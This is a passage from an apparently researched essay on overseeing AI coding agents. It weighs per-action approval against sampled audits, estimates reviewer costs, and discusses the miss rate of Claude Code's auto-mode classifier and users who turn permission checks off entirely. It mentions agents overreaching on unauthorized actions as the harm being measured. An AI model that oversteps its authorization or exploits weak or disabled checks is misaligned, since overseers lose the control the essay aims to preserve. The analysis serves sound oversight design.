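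After a false alarm, a reviewer should be able to restore the grant more quickly, within hours, by recording why the blocked edit was harmless. Approvals resume before that review takes place. If a classifier like auto mode's reviewed all 1,000 edits each day and wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, it would produce four false alarms a day.

### What the audits cost

If an audit takes two minutes, 3,750 of them take 125 hours. The people in Yan's study who decided everything spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that rate, approving 1,000 edits takes 2.2 hours a day, while 42 audits take 1.4 hours, so dropping approvals saves only about 0.8 hours a day. With a new model every 60 days, the company would never recover the 125 hours, because doing so would take roughly 160 days.

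The result changes with volume, because the number of audits depends on the target, not on how much the agent does. At 10,000 edits a day, approvals would take about 22 hours of work and audits would still take 1.4, so the company would recover the time it initially spent in about six days. The procedure therefore suits frequent actions, or many agents that do the same work. This calculation leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for approval, which may matter more to the company than the eight seconds a reviewer spends on each edit.

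Two minutes may also be too little for a reliable audit. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people independently judged whether 106 changes by agents in simulated office tasks were authorized. They reached a clear majority on 78, and 72 of those judgments matched the reference answer. Reviewers can evidently be accurate when a case is clear, but a company needs a rule for unclear cases like the other 28. It could, for example, ask the person who gave the agent the task. Using three reviewers for every audit would triple the reviewing time to 375 hours.

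Auditing becomes impractical when the possible harm is severe. A target of 1 harmful action in 100,000 would require 375,000 audits, or 12,500 hours. Audits also find harm only after it has happened. For actions that could cause severe harm, a company does better to keep requiring approval or to make the effects repairable. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval methods inside software that can roll back a blocked command and tell the agent why it was blocked, but a rollback can't recall an email or a payment.

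### When users switch the prompts off

People can respond to strict rules by turning off all permission checks. Claude Code's most permissive mode still prompts users before certain deletions, such as erasing their home directory, but Anthropic later added a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that turns off this prompt too.

A weaker check that people leave on can stop more harm than a stricter one they turn off. Anthropic has found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks. If harmful actions were spread evenly across sessions, perfect human review of the other three quarters would stop 75% of them. Auto mode, with a miss rate of 17%, would stop 83% if everyone used it. But that miss rate comes from 52 test cases, and the true rate could be 30%, in which case auto mode would stop 70%. Some people also follow Anthropic's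 advice and turn off checks inside isolated containers, where an agent can do less damage.

Yan's participants blocked the most overreach when they had to decide whether to allow each action, but they saw only 18 prompts and couldn't turn them off. The study therefore can't show how many people would put up with such a rule for months.

The procedure reduces the temptation to skip checks by removing prompts for frequent, repairable actions, which cause most of the interruptions, and keeping them for rare, serious ones. Claude Code also lets a company's administrators disable the mode that skips checks. Employees who still find the rules too burdensome may move their work to another agent whose logs the company doesn't see.
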